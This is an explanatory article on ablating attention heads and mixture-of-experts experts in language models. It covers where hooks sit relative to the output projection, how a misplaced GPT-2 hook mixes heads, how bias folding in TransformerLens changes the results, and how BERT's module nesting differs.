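# Do ablation masks remove what they claim to? Hooks, masks and side effects when suppressing attention heads and experts

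## What attention heads and experts add, and what it means to remove them

An ablation experiment tests which parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. The researcher replaces a component's activation (the numbers it computes on a given input) with zero, an average or another value, and measures how the output changes. In language models, the component is usually an attention head, which moves information from one word of a text to another, or an expert, one of many parallel sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. An ablation mask is a list of on/off values specifying which heads or experts to suppress in a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to prediction. If a model loses a skill with four heads off but keeps it with four others off, it is natural to conclude that the first four implement the skill, an inference researchers call localisation.

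Ablation caught on because inspecting attention patterns had proved unreliable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how early work treated these patterns as explanations until experiments showed that very different patterns could produce the same prediction. Switching a head off gives causal evidence that inspecting its pattern doesn't. But the inference only holds if the mask removes the intended contribution and little else, which depends on fairly simple arithmetic inside the model.

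### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised a picture of this process in which every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, a score for every possible next token, and these become probabilities.

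For a single block at token position t, the update used by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, amounts to

new stream = old stream + (one vector per attention head) + (feed-forward output)

The residual stream is a sum, so a component can be removed by deleting its term. Because each layer computes its term from the sum so far, deleting an early term also changes the input to every later layer.

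### What a head adds

Let x_j be the vector that the attention layer receives at position j (in most models, a normalised copy of the residual stream). Each head h multiplies x_j by its own matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives attention weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one over the tokens up to and including i. The head's output is the weighted sum of value vectors:

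z_h = Σ_j A_ij v_j

This vector is small, often 64 or 128 numbers, and is not yet in the coordinates of the residual stream. Standard code lays the outputs of all H heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one matrix, the output projection W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut W_O into blocks, one per head, without changing the result:

[z_1, z_2, …, z_H] W_O + b_O = z_1 W_O^1 + z_2 W_O^2 + … + z_H W_O^H + b_O

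The direct contribution of head h is z_h W_O^h, the vector it adds to the residual stream in the unaltered forward pass. Setting z_h to zero removes exactly this term from the layer's output.

The output bias b_O, a constant vector that some models add after the projection, does not belong to any head. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their equations for simplicity. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) splits the bias equally between the heads, which is a bookkeeping assumption. Keeping b_O as a separate term is safer, since a mask that zeroes head outputs does not remove it.

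In recent models that use grouped-query attention, several heads share a single set of keys and values (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*). Each head still has its own z_h and its own block of W_O, so the sum over heads holds, but zeroing a shared value vector affects all the heads that use it.

### What an expert adds

A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of the feed-forward layer. It holds N experts, each a feed-forward network in its own right, and a router, usually a single matrix that turns the incoming vector x into one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection) and adds up their outputs:

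y = Σ g_i E_i(x) over the selected experts + the outputs of any shared experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is its weight, which the layer derives from the router's scores. Routed experts process only the tokens the router assigns to them, while a shared expert processes every token. The layer adds the result y to the residual stream, just as an ordinary feed-forward layer adds its output. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checks this numerically on two Granite models. The direct contribution of a routed expert is therefore g_i E_i(x) on the tokens that reach it and zero on all others.

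The number of experts varies between models, as does the number used for each token. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and selects 8 for each token, with none shared. Qwen1.5-MoE selects 4 of 60 and adds 4 shared experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64 and adds 2, according to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025). If OLMoE's router spread its tokens evenly, switching off one expert would directly affect about one token in eight, whereas an attention head adds something at every position.

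The definition of the weight g_i differs between models. Suppose a layer has four experts, a softmax over the router's scores gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2, so the router selects experts 1 and 2. Some models renormalise these two weights to sum to one, giving 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Others keep 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) renormalises, and its layers have 16 routed experts, 2 of them active, plus one shared expert whose output is added at the end without a weight.

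The literature is inconsistent about which models renormalise their routing weights. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the renormalised formula as the general rule in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* and apply their analysis to OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, among others. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), a study of deleting experts, lists renormalised weights as the trained behaviour of Granite and Moonlight but not of OLMoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The difference matters quite a lot for an ablation, and the model's own code is a more reliable source than a formula in a paper's background section.

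### How code gets at these quantities

In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, a model consists of nested modules. A block is a module, and so are the attention layer inside it and that layer's output projection. A forward hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module to read or change its output, and a pre-hook does the same for its input. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that when the model calls a module, the pre-hooks run first, then the module's computation, then the forward hooks. According to the documentation text in Deepchecks' *MnistModel.register_forward_hook*, a forward hook can also alter the input, but this has no effect on the computation because it has already finished.

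A pre-hook on the output projection receives the attention heads' separate vectors, z_1 to z_H, concatenated, and can zero one of them. Kadir and colleagues ablate heads this way. A forward hook on the whole attention layer receives the sum, after W_O has mixed the heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing GPT-2 code that tried to zero a single head from such a hook.

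Specialised libraries make the right place easier to find. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes modules that return their input unchanged, which the library puts at named positions in the model so that users can attach functions to them. The position called hook_z holds the head outputs before projection, and the documentation's example zeroes head 3 of block 5 there. It also warns that manually added hooks stay active until the user removes them. A forgotten ablation hook will therefore also ablate the next baseline run.

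### From a score to a localisation claim

Kadir and colleagues give a compact example of the whole chain. Their prompts contain a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, followed by a request to copy one of the two. For each head they compute an ablation score:

score(h) = average over prompts of [log p(correct answer) − log p(correct answer, with z_h set to 0)]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the ablation halved the probability of the correct answer's first token, taken as a geometric average over the prompts. Heads are ranked by this score, but a high score could also come from a head that the model needs for everything, so the paper repeats the ablation on control tasks, which are naming the category of the record, explaining what "IP" stands for, and doing arithmetic. A head is kept only if removing it hurts retrieval more than it hurts the controls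 on average. The paper also copies head outputs from one prompt's run into another's (activation patching) to test whether a head's output can raise the probability of the answer where the question didn't ask for it. After a further filter, between 1 and 9 heads remain per model, out of 128 to 1,152 candidates.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares zeroing four chosen heads with zeroing four control heads from the same layer, in both cases at the input to the output projection. The unaltered model scores 0.843 on a test task. It scores 0.151 with the chosen heads zeroed and 0.847 with the control heads zeroed. Zeroing the control heads raises the model's general prediction error from 1.706 to 1.802, nearly as much as zeroing the chosen heads, which raises it to 1.823, so the drop in the task score is hard to attribute to general damage.

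The same experiment shows why single-head scores can mislead. Zeroing the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, which adds up to 0.366, but zeroing them together lowers it by 0.692. Presumably the heads partly compensate for one another, and a researcher who tested them only one at a time would have dismissed at least one.

All of this reasoning takes for granted that "with z_h set to 0" describes what the code did.

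### Subtraction, blocking and exclusion

"Remove this component" can mean at least three different things, and papers use the word ablation for all of them.

*Subtraction* deletes the component's direct contribution and leaves the rest of the layer alone. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each head's term z_h W_O^h by a switch ξ_h, which is either 0 or 1. The paper distinguishes this from a milder operation that rescales a component's direct effect on the final logits without changing the residual stream. Subtraction changes the stream, so every later layer receives different input. When a mask covers heads in several layers, the vector removed in a later layer is therefore what the head would have added in the already altered run, which may differ from its direct contribution in the original run.

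*Blocking* stops information from flowing along a path while the component keeps running. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), the path is a set of chosen token pairs. The code sets their attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero weight. The remaining weights still sum to one, and the head still adds something. Suppose a head gives weight 0.2 to the first token and 0.8 to a name, with projected values of 1 and 5. Its contribution is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. Subtraction reduces this to 0. Blocking the path from the name moves all the weight to the first token, so the head contributes 1.

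Sen Sharma and colleagues look for heads that encode the next step of a programming task and find 122 of them in a 64-layer coding model. They then "blind" these heads by restricting their attention to the first token, and note that the blinded heads still contribute that token's value. Blinding the 122 heads leaves the model's ability to write the next step largely intact, while blinding a broader set of 250 reduces it sharply. This tests whether the model needs those heads to have access to the task and the code so far. Removing the heads' output entirely would be a different test, and the model could do worse on it.

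*Exclusion* runs the model as if the component were unavailable, so that others take its place. This applies mainly to experts, because attention layers have no router that could call in a substitute head. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses this type of mask, restricting the top-k selection to a list of allowed experts. In the earlier four-expert example with renormalised weights, removing expert 1 by subtraction shrinks the layer's routed output to 0.375 E_2(x). Removing it by exclusion brings in expert 3, and the output becomes 0.667 E_2(x) + 0.333 E_3(x). Subtraction tests how well the model does with a gap in the sum, while exclusion tests how well it does with a replacement, so the same expert could look vital under one and dispensable under the other.

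Any working mask performs one of these operations, and which one depends mostly on where in the block the mask acts. Errors arise when someone interprets the result as if a different operation had produced it.

| Point in the block | Typical mask | What the mask does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores (before the softmax) | Minus infinity for chosen token pairs | Blocking: the other tokens take over the weight, and the head still contributes |
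| Attention weights (after the softmax) | Zeros, or a fixed pattern | All zeros: subtraction. A fixed pattern: blocking, with the head still contributing |
| Head outputs z_h, before W_O | Zero for one head | Subtraction of z_h W_O^h |
| Attention layer output, after W_O | Zero for the whole vector | Subtraction of all heads together, and of b_O if the model has one |
| Router scores | Minus infinity for one expert | Exclusion: the next expert in the ranking takes the place |
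| Expert weights g_i, after selection | Zero for one expert | Subtraction of g_i E_i(x), unless the code renormalises afterwards |
| Expert outputs E_i(x) | Zero for one expert | Subtraction of g_i E_i(x), with the other weights unchanged |

A method's name in a paper is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Mean ablation normally replaces an activation with its average over a reference dataset, and *Deneb-Vritra* does this to head outputs, averaging over the token positions of 80 items. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) also reports mean-ablating heads, but its code overwrites the attention weights, giving equal weight to every token up to the current one. The head then adds an average of the values from the input text, so it still passes on information from that text but no longer selects between tokens.

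## Zeroing one head after the output projection

Zeroing a slice of the attention module's output in GPT-2 small doesn't remove a single head. Each attention layer has 12 heads, each of which outputs 64 numbers per token position, and the vector the layer returns at each position has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. A researcher who wants to switch off head 3 may well attach a forward hook to the module, cut the returned vector into twelve slices of 64, and set slice 3 to zero. But the output projection W_O has already mixed all twelve heads into every one of the 768 numbers, so slice 3 contains part of each head's contribution.

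Huang measured how far this hook's results are from those of a correct one. The two look almost identical in code. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used open-source library of model implementations, GPT-2's output projection is a module named c_proj, and the mask belongs in a pre-hook on that module:

```
# misplaced: forward hook on the attention module
def hook(module, args, output):
    output[0][..., 64*h : 64*(h+1)] = 0

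# correct: forward pre-hook on c_proj
def pre_hook(module, args):
    args[0][..., 64*h : 64*(h+1)] = 0
```

Both versions use the same indices, and both tensors are 768 wide, so neither version produces an error message. Both can change the model's predictions.

### Two heads and four channels

Take a layer with two heads, each producing two numbers, and a residual stream with four channels (a channel is one of the numbers in the vector). At some token position the heads produce z_1 = (1, 2) and z_2 = (3, 1). The output projection has four rows:

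- (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which multiply the two numbers from head 1
- (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which multiply the two numbers from head 2

Head 1 contributes 1 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 1, 2). Head 2 contributes 3 × (0, 1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 3, 3, 1). The layer returns their sum.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of head 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
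| Contribution of head 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer output | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Output with head 1 removed correctly | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Output with the misplaced hook on "head 1" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The misplaced hook deleted 2 from the first channel and 5 from the second. Head 2 had supplied 1 of the 2 and 3 of the 5, so 4 of the 7 deleted units came from the head that the experiment was supposed to leave alone. Half of head 1's contribution, the 1 in channel 3 and the 2 in channel 4, is still there.

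The misplaced hook for "head 2" deletes (0, 0, 4, 3). Of those 7 units, 3 came from head 1 and 4 from head 2, the same split as before. The two supposed single-head ablations therefore delete the same mixture of heads, only from different channels.

The misplaced hook can reverse the conclusion about which head matters more. Suppose the score of the correct answer is the value of channel 2. Correctly removing head 1 lowers the score from 5 to 3, and correctly removing head 2 lowers it from 5 to 2, so head 2 matters somewhat more. With the misplaced hook, trying to remove head 1 lowers the score from 5 to 0, and trying to remove head 2 leaves it at 5. A researcher would then report that the score depends entirely on head 1.

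In both versions the two drops add up to 5, because the slices sum to the layer's full output, just as the heads' contributions do. Checking that the single-head effects add up would therefore not reveal the mistake. Masking every head at once would not reveal it either, because either hook then zeroes the whole output vector, apart from the output bias.

### Heads own rows of W_O, not columns

W_O has one row for every number that the heads produce and one column for every channel of the residual stream. Each head owns a block of rows, and each row runs across all the columns. Elhage and colleagues' decomposition of the layer into one term per head cuts the matrix between rows. The misplaced hook in effect cuts it between columns, and columns don't belong to heads. For head h, the two masks delete

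correct: z_h W_O^h, in all channels

misplaced: z_1 W_O^1 + z_2 W_O^2 + … + z_H W_O^H + b_O, in the channels of slice h only

The intended and actual ablations overlap only in what head h adds to its own slice, which is 64 of the 768 channels in GPT-2 small. If all twelve heads contributed about equally and spread their contributions evenly over the channels, the misplaced hook would remove about a twelfth of head h's contribution, and about eleven twelfths of what it removed would come from the other heads. These fractions are only a rough guide, because real heads contribute less evenly and their contributions can have opposite signs and cancel.

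The misplaced hook would correctly remove one head if W_O were block-diagonal, so that each head wrote only to the slice with its own number, and the layer had no output bias. But the architecture doesn't require W_O to be block-diagonal. W_O can send any head's output to any channel, so a channel's position doesn't show which heads wrote to it.

A score from the misplaced hook measures how much the model depends on everything the attention layer writes to those 64 channels, not how much it depends on a particular head. The score may even be stable from one dataset to the next, which would make it look trustworthy.

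A forward hook on the whole attention module can still remove the head's contribution. If the code has saved z_h, the hook can compute z_h W_O^h and subtract all 768 numbers from the module's output, which gives the same result as the pre-hook up to rounding.

Part of the confusion may come from the phrase "head output", which has two meanings in the literature. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses it for the vector before the projection, here called z_h, and notes that other work first multiplies this vector by the head's part of W_O. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 64 numbers before this multiplication and 768 after it. A 64-number slice of the module's output fits neither definition, because it has the same length as z_h but its entries are coordinates in the 768-dimensional output space.

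### How far apart the results are

Huang compared the two hooks on a small copying task. Each prompt has the form "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", using four different common English words that are each a single token, and the correct continuation is the fourth word. The script generated 200 examples and put 100 in a discovery set for ranking heads and 100 in a held-out set for checking the heads chosen. Each of the model's 144 heads is scored by the drop in the log-probability of the correct word when the hook is active, averaged over the examples. Log-probability captures small losses of confidence that don't change the model's top answer.

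On the discovery set, the scores from the two hooks have a Pearson correlation of 0.057 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.110. Two unrelated lists of 144 numbers would have a correlation between about −0.16 and 0.16 in 95% of cases, so both values are compatible with no relationship. None of the five highest-scoring heads under one hook are in the top five under the other.

The lack of overlap adds little evidence beyond the correlations, since two random sets of five heads out of 144 would have no heads in common about 84% of the time. But a researcher who used the incorrect hook to select the five highest-scoring heads for further study would have studied five wrong ones. With the correct hook, the top five are heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11.

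Sampling noise probably does not explain the disagreement, because the correct hook produces almost the same ranking of the 144 heads on the discovery and held-out sets (Spearman correlation 0.974).

The average absolute difference between the two scores for the same head is 0.067 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Huang describes this as comparable to the effect of the five selected heads, which lower the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average on the held-out set. That seems to overstate the difference, which is about a sixth as large. A better comparison is with heads drawn at random, which lower the log-probability by 0.029 nats on average, though this figure lets positive and negative effects cancel. The difference between the two scores is more than twice that, so for most heads the choice of hook probably matters at least as much as the choice of head.

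The near-total lack of correlation between the hooks is a bit surprising. Four of the five heads that the correct hook selects are in the first two layers, and one might expect damage to even the wrong part of an important layer to hurt performance, which would produce some agreement between the hooks. Apparently this effect wasn't large enough here, but the summary figures do not separate differences between layers from differences within them.

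Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 72 heads. The Pearson correlation was 0.001 and the top fives were again disjoint, which would happen by chance about 69% of the time with 72 heads. The repeat helps rule out a fluke in one set of weights, but it is a limited check because DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 with the same attention design.

The study tests no model from an unrelated family, and it compares the hooks on only one task, with one way of dividing the examples, and only under zero ablation. Mean ablation after the projection would have the same flaw, since it would replace 64 mixed channels with their averages, but the size of the error could differ. The algebra holds for any model whose W_O mixes heads across channels, but how badly the ranking suffers has to be measured in each model. A correlation near zero in two GPT-2 variants doesn't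 guarantee one near zero elsewhere.

### Where the faulty hook came from

Huang found the misplaced hook in existing GPT-2 code that nobody had audited. The paper names no published result that depends on it, so there is no estimate of how many findings the error has affected.

This mistake is easy to make. A thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, contains essentially the same code. The poster attaches a forward hook to the attention module, reshapes the returned tensor into 32 heads and zeroes one of them. The module's path in the code matches the Transformers library's Llama-style models, in which the attention module applies the output projection before it returns. A second hook splits the returned tensor the same way to save the "output" of chosen heads, so the saved data have the same fault as the ablation.

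The poster noticed that the ablation changed the model's output but not the recorded attention weights, and suspected that the hooks were running in the wrong order. The reply suggests a setting that makes one hook run before another. No one in the thread mentions W_O. The unchanged weights were a hint that the hook acted at the end of the layer's computation. The layer computes its attention weights before the tensor that the hook edits, so reordering the hooks could not have changed those weights within the layer.

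### Masks in the right place

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) describe their masks precisely enough to rule out this error. They test whether a model uses the same components to recall a fact when the question format changes, for instance from naming the capital of France to picking it from four options. For each fact-format pair, they optimise a mask over attention heads and feed-forward neurons to find a small set of components whose removal stops the model from answering correctly in that format but leaves other formats and other facts intact.

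A pre-hook on W_O multiplies each head's slice of the input by 0 or 1. A second pre-hook does the same for single neurons at the input to W_down, the matrix that maps the feed-forward layer's internal values back into the residual stream. Both masks act on the input because each number there belongs to a single head or neuron, and the matrix then mixes them all into every output number. The paper points out that both masks are equivalent to zeroing parameters, which for a head are its rows of W_O. The two sides of W_down are harder to confuse than those of W_O, because the feed-forward layer usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has channels, while the input and output of W_O have the same width in GPT-2.

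On one set of facts, the official languages of countries, the masks lower OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the targeted pairs by 29% to 89% in relative terms, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format changes by at most 8%. These figures alone don't prove that the mask works as described, because the optimiser searches for any set of switches that produces this pattern. It might have found such a set even if the switches had controlled slices of mixed channels. Elhelo and colleagues can describe the result in terms of heads because of where the hook is placed.

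Other recent papers report intervening at an equally safe point. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies activations from one run into another at TransformerLens' hook_z. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer for tabular data and intervenes on the concatenated head outputs, before the layer multiplies them by W_O.

A hook in the right place can still zero the wrong numbers if it uses the wrong head length. In GPT-2, the length of a head's output equals the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads, and the code in the forum thread computes it this way. Kadir and colleagues, who work with Qwen and Gemma models, explicitly avoid that assumption and take the head length from the model's own definition. In a model with a residual stream of width 2,560 and 32 heads of 128 numbers each, the input to W_O has 32 × 128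 = 4,096 numbers, but the division gives a head length of 2,560 / 32 = 80. A pre-hook that zeroes the second group of 80 numbers would remove the last 48 numbers of the first head and the first 32 of the second.

In such a model, the misplaced hook, which zeroes slices of 128 channels, runs out of channels after 20 heads. In PyTorch, assigning zero to a slice beyond the end of a tensor does nothing and raises no error, so the last 12 heads would all get a score of exactly zero.

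The mask also needs a set of token positions to apply to. Kadir and colleagues suppress a head at every position, because a later layer can read what the head wrote at an earlier position and carry it to the end of the prompt. Suppressing the head only at the final position, where the model produces its answer, would leave that route open. When they copy a head's output between runs in the same paper, they do so only at the final position, so the two interventions on the same head affect different sets of paths.

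In some models, even a correct pre-hook changes the contributions of the remaining heads. OLMo-2 and Gemma-2, the two model families in which Elhelo and colleagues mask heads, normalise the attention layer's output after W_O and before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then applies learned scaling factors. In the two-head example, the full output (2, 5, 4, 3) has a root mean square of 3.67. Removing head 1 leaves (1, 3, 3, 1), which has a root mean square of 2.24. The model now divides head 2's contribution by 2.24 instead of 3.67, so it enters the residual stream about 1.6 times as large as before. A researcher who wants to remove a head without rescaling the others can record the divisor from the unaltered run and reuse it in the ablated one.

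## Masking every head in a layer

Masking every head in a layer shows how much a model depends on attention at that depth, and it is also a tempting quick check that per-head hooks work. It looks safer than masking one head because the code can't pick the wrong slice, but it often leaves something behind in the layer's output. In some recent models, it also leaves three quarters of the layers mixing tokens as usual.

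### What remains of the layer's output

Zeroing every z_h before the output projection removes the heads' contributions, but the layer still adds the output bias b_O to the residual stream. If every slice is zeroed after the projection instead, b_O is also deleted and the layer adds 0.

A different constant can remain if the model has value biases. In such a model, each head adds a fixed vector b_V^h to all its value vectors, so v_j = x_j W_V^h + b_V^h, where W_V^h is the head's value matrix. The head's output is then

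z_h = Σ_j A_ij (x_j W_V^h + b_V^h) = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V^h + b_V^h

The last step holds because the attention weights A_ij sum to one. The head's value bias therefore adds the same vector, b_V^h W_O^h, to the residual stream at every position, whatever the head attends to.

The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) includes this derivation in a comment, which concludes that the value bias of a head "has nothing to do with the head". The library can therefore fold the value biases into the output bias. It sets every b_V^h to zero and replaces b_O with

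b_O' = b_O + Σ_h b_V^h W_O^h

Folding doesn't change what the unaltered model computes. But zeroing every head now leaves b_O' instead of b_O.

The two-head example from the previous section shows the size of the difference. The heads produced z_1 = (1, 2) and z_2 = (3, 1), and their contributions summed to (2, 5, 4, 3). Suppose the layer also has an output bias of (0, 1, 0, 1), and value biases account for (1, 0) of z_1 and (0, 1) of z_2. W_O maps these value-bias parts to (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which sum to (2, 0, 1, 1).

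| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer output | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Every slice zeroed after W_O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every head zeroed before W_O, original weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every head zeroed before W_O, after folding | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the three remainders depends on the input text, so all three masks remove attention in the sense that they stop the layer from moving information between tokens. (Masking every key in the attention scores is different, because a softmax can't return all zeros.) The constants still matter, because the later layers were trained with b_O' in the stream at every position. Removing it shifts their input in a way unrelated to what the heads read. Comparing the length of b_O' with the typical length of the layer's output gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

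Folding also changes the result of zeroing a single head. Suppose the correct answer's score is the value of channel 1, which is 2 in the full output. With the original weights, zeroing either head lowers the score to 1. After folding, zeroing either head leaves it at 2. The heads therefore appear to matter only in the original version, even though both versions give identical predictions on every input when no head is ablated.

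Mean ablation avoids the problem because it gives the same output before and after folding. With the original weights, the average of z_h over the reference dataset includes b_V^h, so the replacement value does too. After folding, the average no longer includes b_V^h, but the output bias adds its contribution.

Whether to zero-ablate with the original or the folded weights depends on the question. Pruning a head deletes its value bias along with its other parameters, and zero ablation with the original weights does the same. For localisation, the folded weights seem preferable, because a constant that the head adds to every text doesn't show what the head does with any particular one.

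### When TransformerLens folds the value biases

TransformerLens has two ways of loading a model, with opposite defaults. The older one, HookedTransformer, copies the weights into the library's own implementation and processes them as it does so. Its loading function, from_pretrained, folds the value biases unless the user sets fold_value_biases=False or calls from_pretrained_no_processing instead.

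Another default, fold_ln, makes the remainder larger. In GPT-2 and similar models, the layer normalisation in front of the attention layer ends by adding a learned bias, here b_LN. The fold_ln option moves this bias into the matrices that come next, which turns the value bias of head h into b_V^h + b_LN W_V^h. The library then folds this larger value bias into the output bias, so an all-heads mask leaves

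b_O + Σ_h (b_V^h + b_LN W_V^h) W_O^h

This applies even to some models without value biases. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library adds value biases of zero to such models, such as GPT-Neo, so that the biases can absorb the contribution from the normalisation. A researcher who finds no value biases in the published weights would therefore be wrong to expect b_O to remain.

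Of HookedTransformer's default processing steps, only value-bias folding changes what zeroing a head removes. HookedTransformer also subtracts the mean from every vector that a layer writes to the residual stream, but the next layer normalisation would have removed that mean anyway. On its own, fold_ln doesn't change z_h, because it only moves the layer normalisation's scale and bias into the head's input weights and biases.

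Turning off the folding takes some care. The function process_weights_, which processes a model already in memory, has no setting for value biases and always folds them, even if the user turns off every step it lists. According to its description, the option refactor_factored_attn_matrices, which is off by default and rewrites each head's matrices in a tidier form, also moves the value biases into b_O.

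TransformerBridge, the newer loader introduced in version 3 of the library, wraps the Hugging Face implementation and keeps the original weights. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes how enable_compatibility_mode() applies the old processing, which includes folding value biases. The same call registers the old hook names and reshapes hook_z so that each head has its own index. Someone who calls it only to make an old ablation script run will also fold the value biases. Passing no_processing=True registers the old names without the folding.

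TransformerLens' table of options describes value-bias folding as "Same numerics, fewer parameters", which is true only if nobody zeroes a head. The version 3 migration guide is also easy to misread on this point. It describes the move to unprocessed weights as the biggest change in behaviour, but the sentence listing the old defaults mentions only fold_ln and the two centring steps. The value biases appear further down, in a comment in the example code.

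The order of calls in a notebook also matters, because enabling compatibility mode overwrites the weights in place. Ablations run before and after that call measure slightly different things, and the original weights can be restored only by reloading the model.

These details affect comparisons between papers. Huang's correct hook for GPT-2 is on the Hugging Face module c_proj, where z_h still includes the value biases. Zeroing a head there removes its value bias, whereas zeroing it at hook_z in a HookedTransformer with default settings leaves the bias in place. The same head can therefore get different scores even though both hooks are in the right position.

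### Why the all-heads check is weak

Many models have no attention biases. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* lists the Baichuan model family as having none on any of the four attention projections. Baichuan also uses RMSNorm, a normalisation that normally adds no bias. In such a model b_O and every b_V^h are zero, so all three remainders are the zero vector.

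In that case, the all-heads check can't distinguish a correct per-head mask from a misplaced one. With every head masked, the layer returns 0 under either hook, so all later activations and the logits are identical. This result shows that the masked slices together cover everything, but it doesn't show that each slice belongs to one head, so it can't confirm that the per-head mask works.

The check also fails to detect other mistakes in how the code divides up the numbers. A mask that swaps heads 3 and 7, switching off each when the user asks for the other, passes. So would a mask that assigned the numbers to heads at random, as long as it left none out.

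The check does detect a mask that misses some heads. With the wrong head length of 80 from the previous section, masking all 32 supposed heads before the projection zeroes only 32 × 80 = 2,560 of the 4,096 numbers. The last 12 actual heads stay unmasked, so the layer's output is clearly not zero. A hook that never runs would also fail the check.

In a model with an output bias, the check is more informative if the researcher inspects the layer's output vector. At every position and for every prompt, it should equal the bias stored in the loaded model, which is b_O or b_O' depending on the folding. An output of exactly zero suggests that the hook is after the projection. Task accuracy is a much poorer guide because losing a whole attention layer may hurt the model about equally with or without the bias. The correct vector confirms only which side of W_O the hook is on, so the single-head masks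 still need a separate test.

### What the hooked module returns

So far, the attention module has returned only the attention layer's output. This is true of GPT-2 but not of BERT, an older, still widely used model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token.

Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, from an older release of the library, nests several modules inside the one called attention. The innermost, attention.self, computes the heads and returns their outputs side by side. The module attention.output then multiplies them by W_O, adds the vector that came into the layer, and normalises the sum. The attention module as a whole returns

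LayerNorm(x + Σ_h z_h W_O^h + b_O)

where x is the incoming residual stream. Zeroing this vector deletes the attention output together with everything that the earlier layers computed.

| Hooked module in BERT | What it returns | What remains in the stream after zeroing it |
|---|---|---|
| attention.self | Head outputs z_1 to z_H, before W_O | LayerNorm(x + b_O) |
| attention.output.dense | The sum over heads plus b_O | LayerNorm(x) |
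| attention.output, or attention | The normalised sum, including x | 0 |

After the last of these interventions, the code passes zeros to the feed-forward layer at every position, so the layer can only return a constant that depends on its biases. The block adds this constant to the attention module's output, which is also zero, and normalises the result. Every position now holds the same vector, whatever the text was. Later attention layers average these identical values, so the positions stay identical. The model therefore makes the same prediction at every position in every text.

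Applying this intervention to each of BERT's layers in turn would reduce accuracy to the level of a fixed guess every time. That result would not justify concluding that every attention layer is indispensable. The error is easy to detect because the model produces the same logits for two unrelated texts.

A forward hook that masks a head's slice of the module's output is misplaced in GPT-2 but correct on BERT's attention.self, because W_O sits outside that module. The code has to follow the model's structure, which can't be inferred from module names.

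Most current decoders, the models that generate text, follow the pre-norm pattern. They normalise the stream before attention, and the block adds the result back afterwards, outside the attention module. Zeroing the module's output then leaves x intact. EasyDeL, a library that reimplements language models in JAX, shows this for GPT-NeoX, and its code also contains a variant of the block that runs attention and the feed-forward layer side by side. The two versions compute

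sequential: u = x + Attention(LN(x)), then y = u + MLP(LN(u))

parallel: y = x + MLP(LN(x)) + Attention(LN(x))

where MLP is the feed-forward layer and LN is layer normalisation. Penzai's *build_gpt_neox_block* gives the parallel formula as the definition of a GPT-NeoX block, and it is the default in Hugging Face's *gpt neox* configuration.

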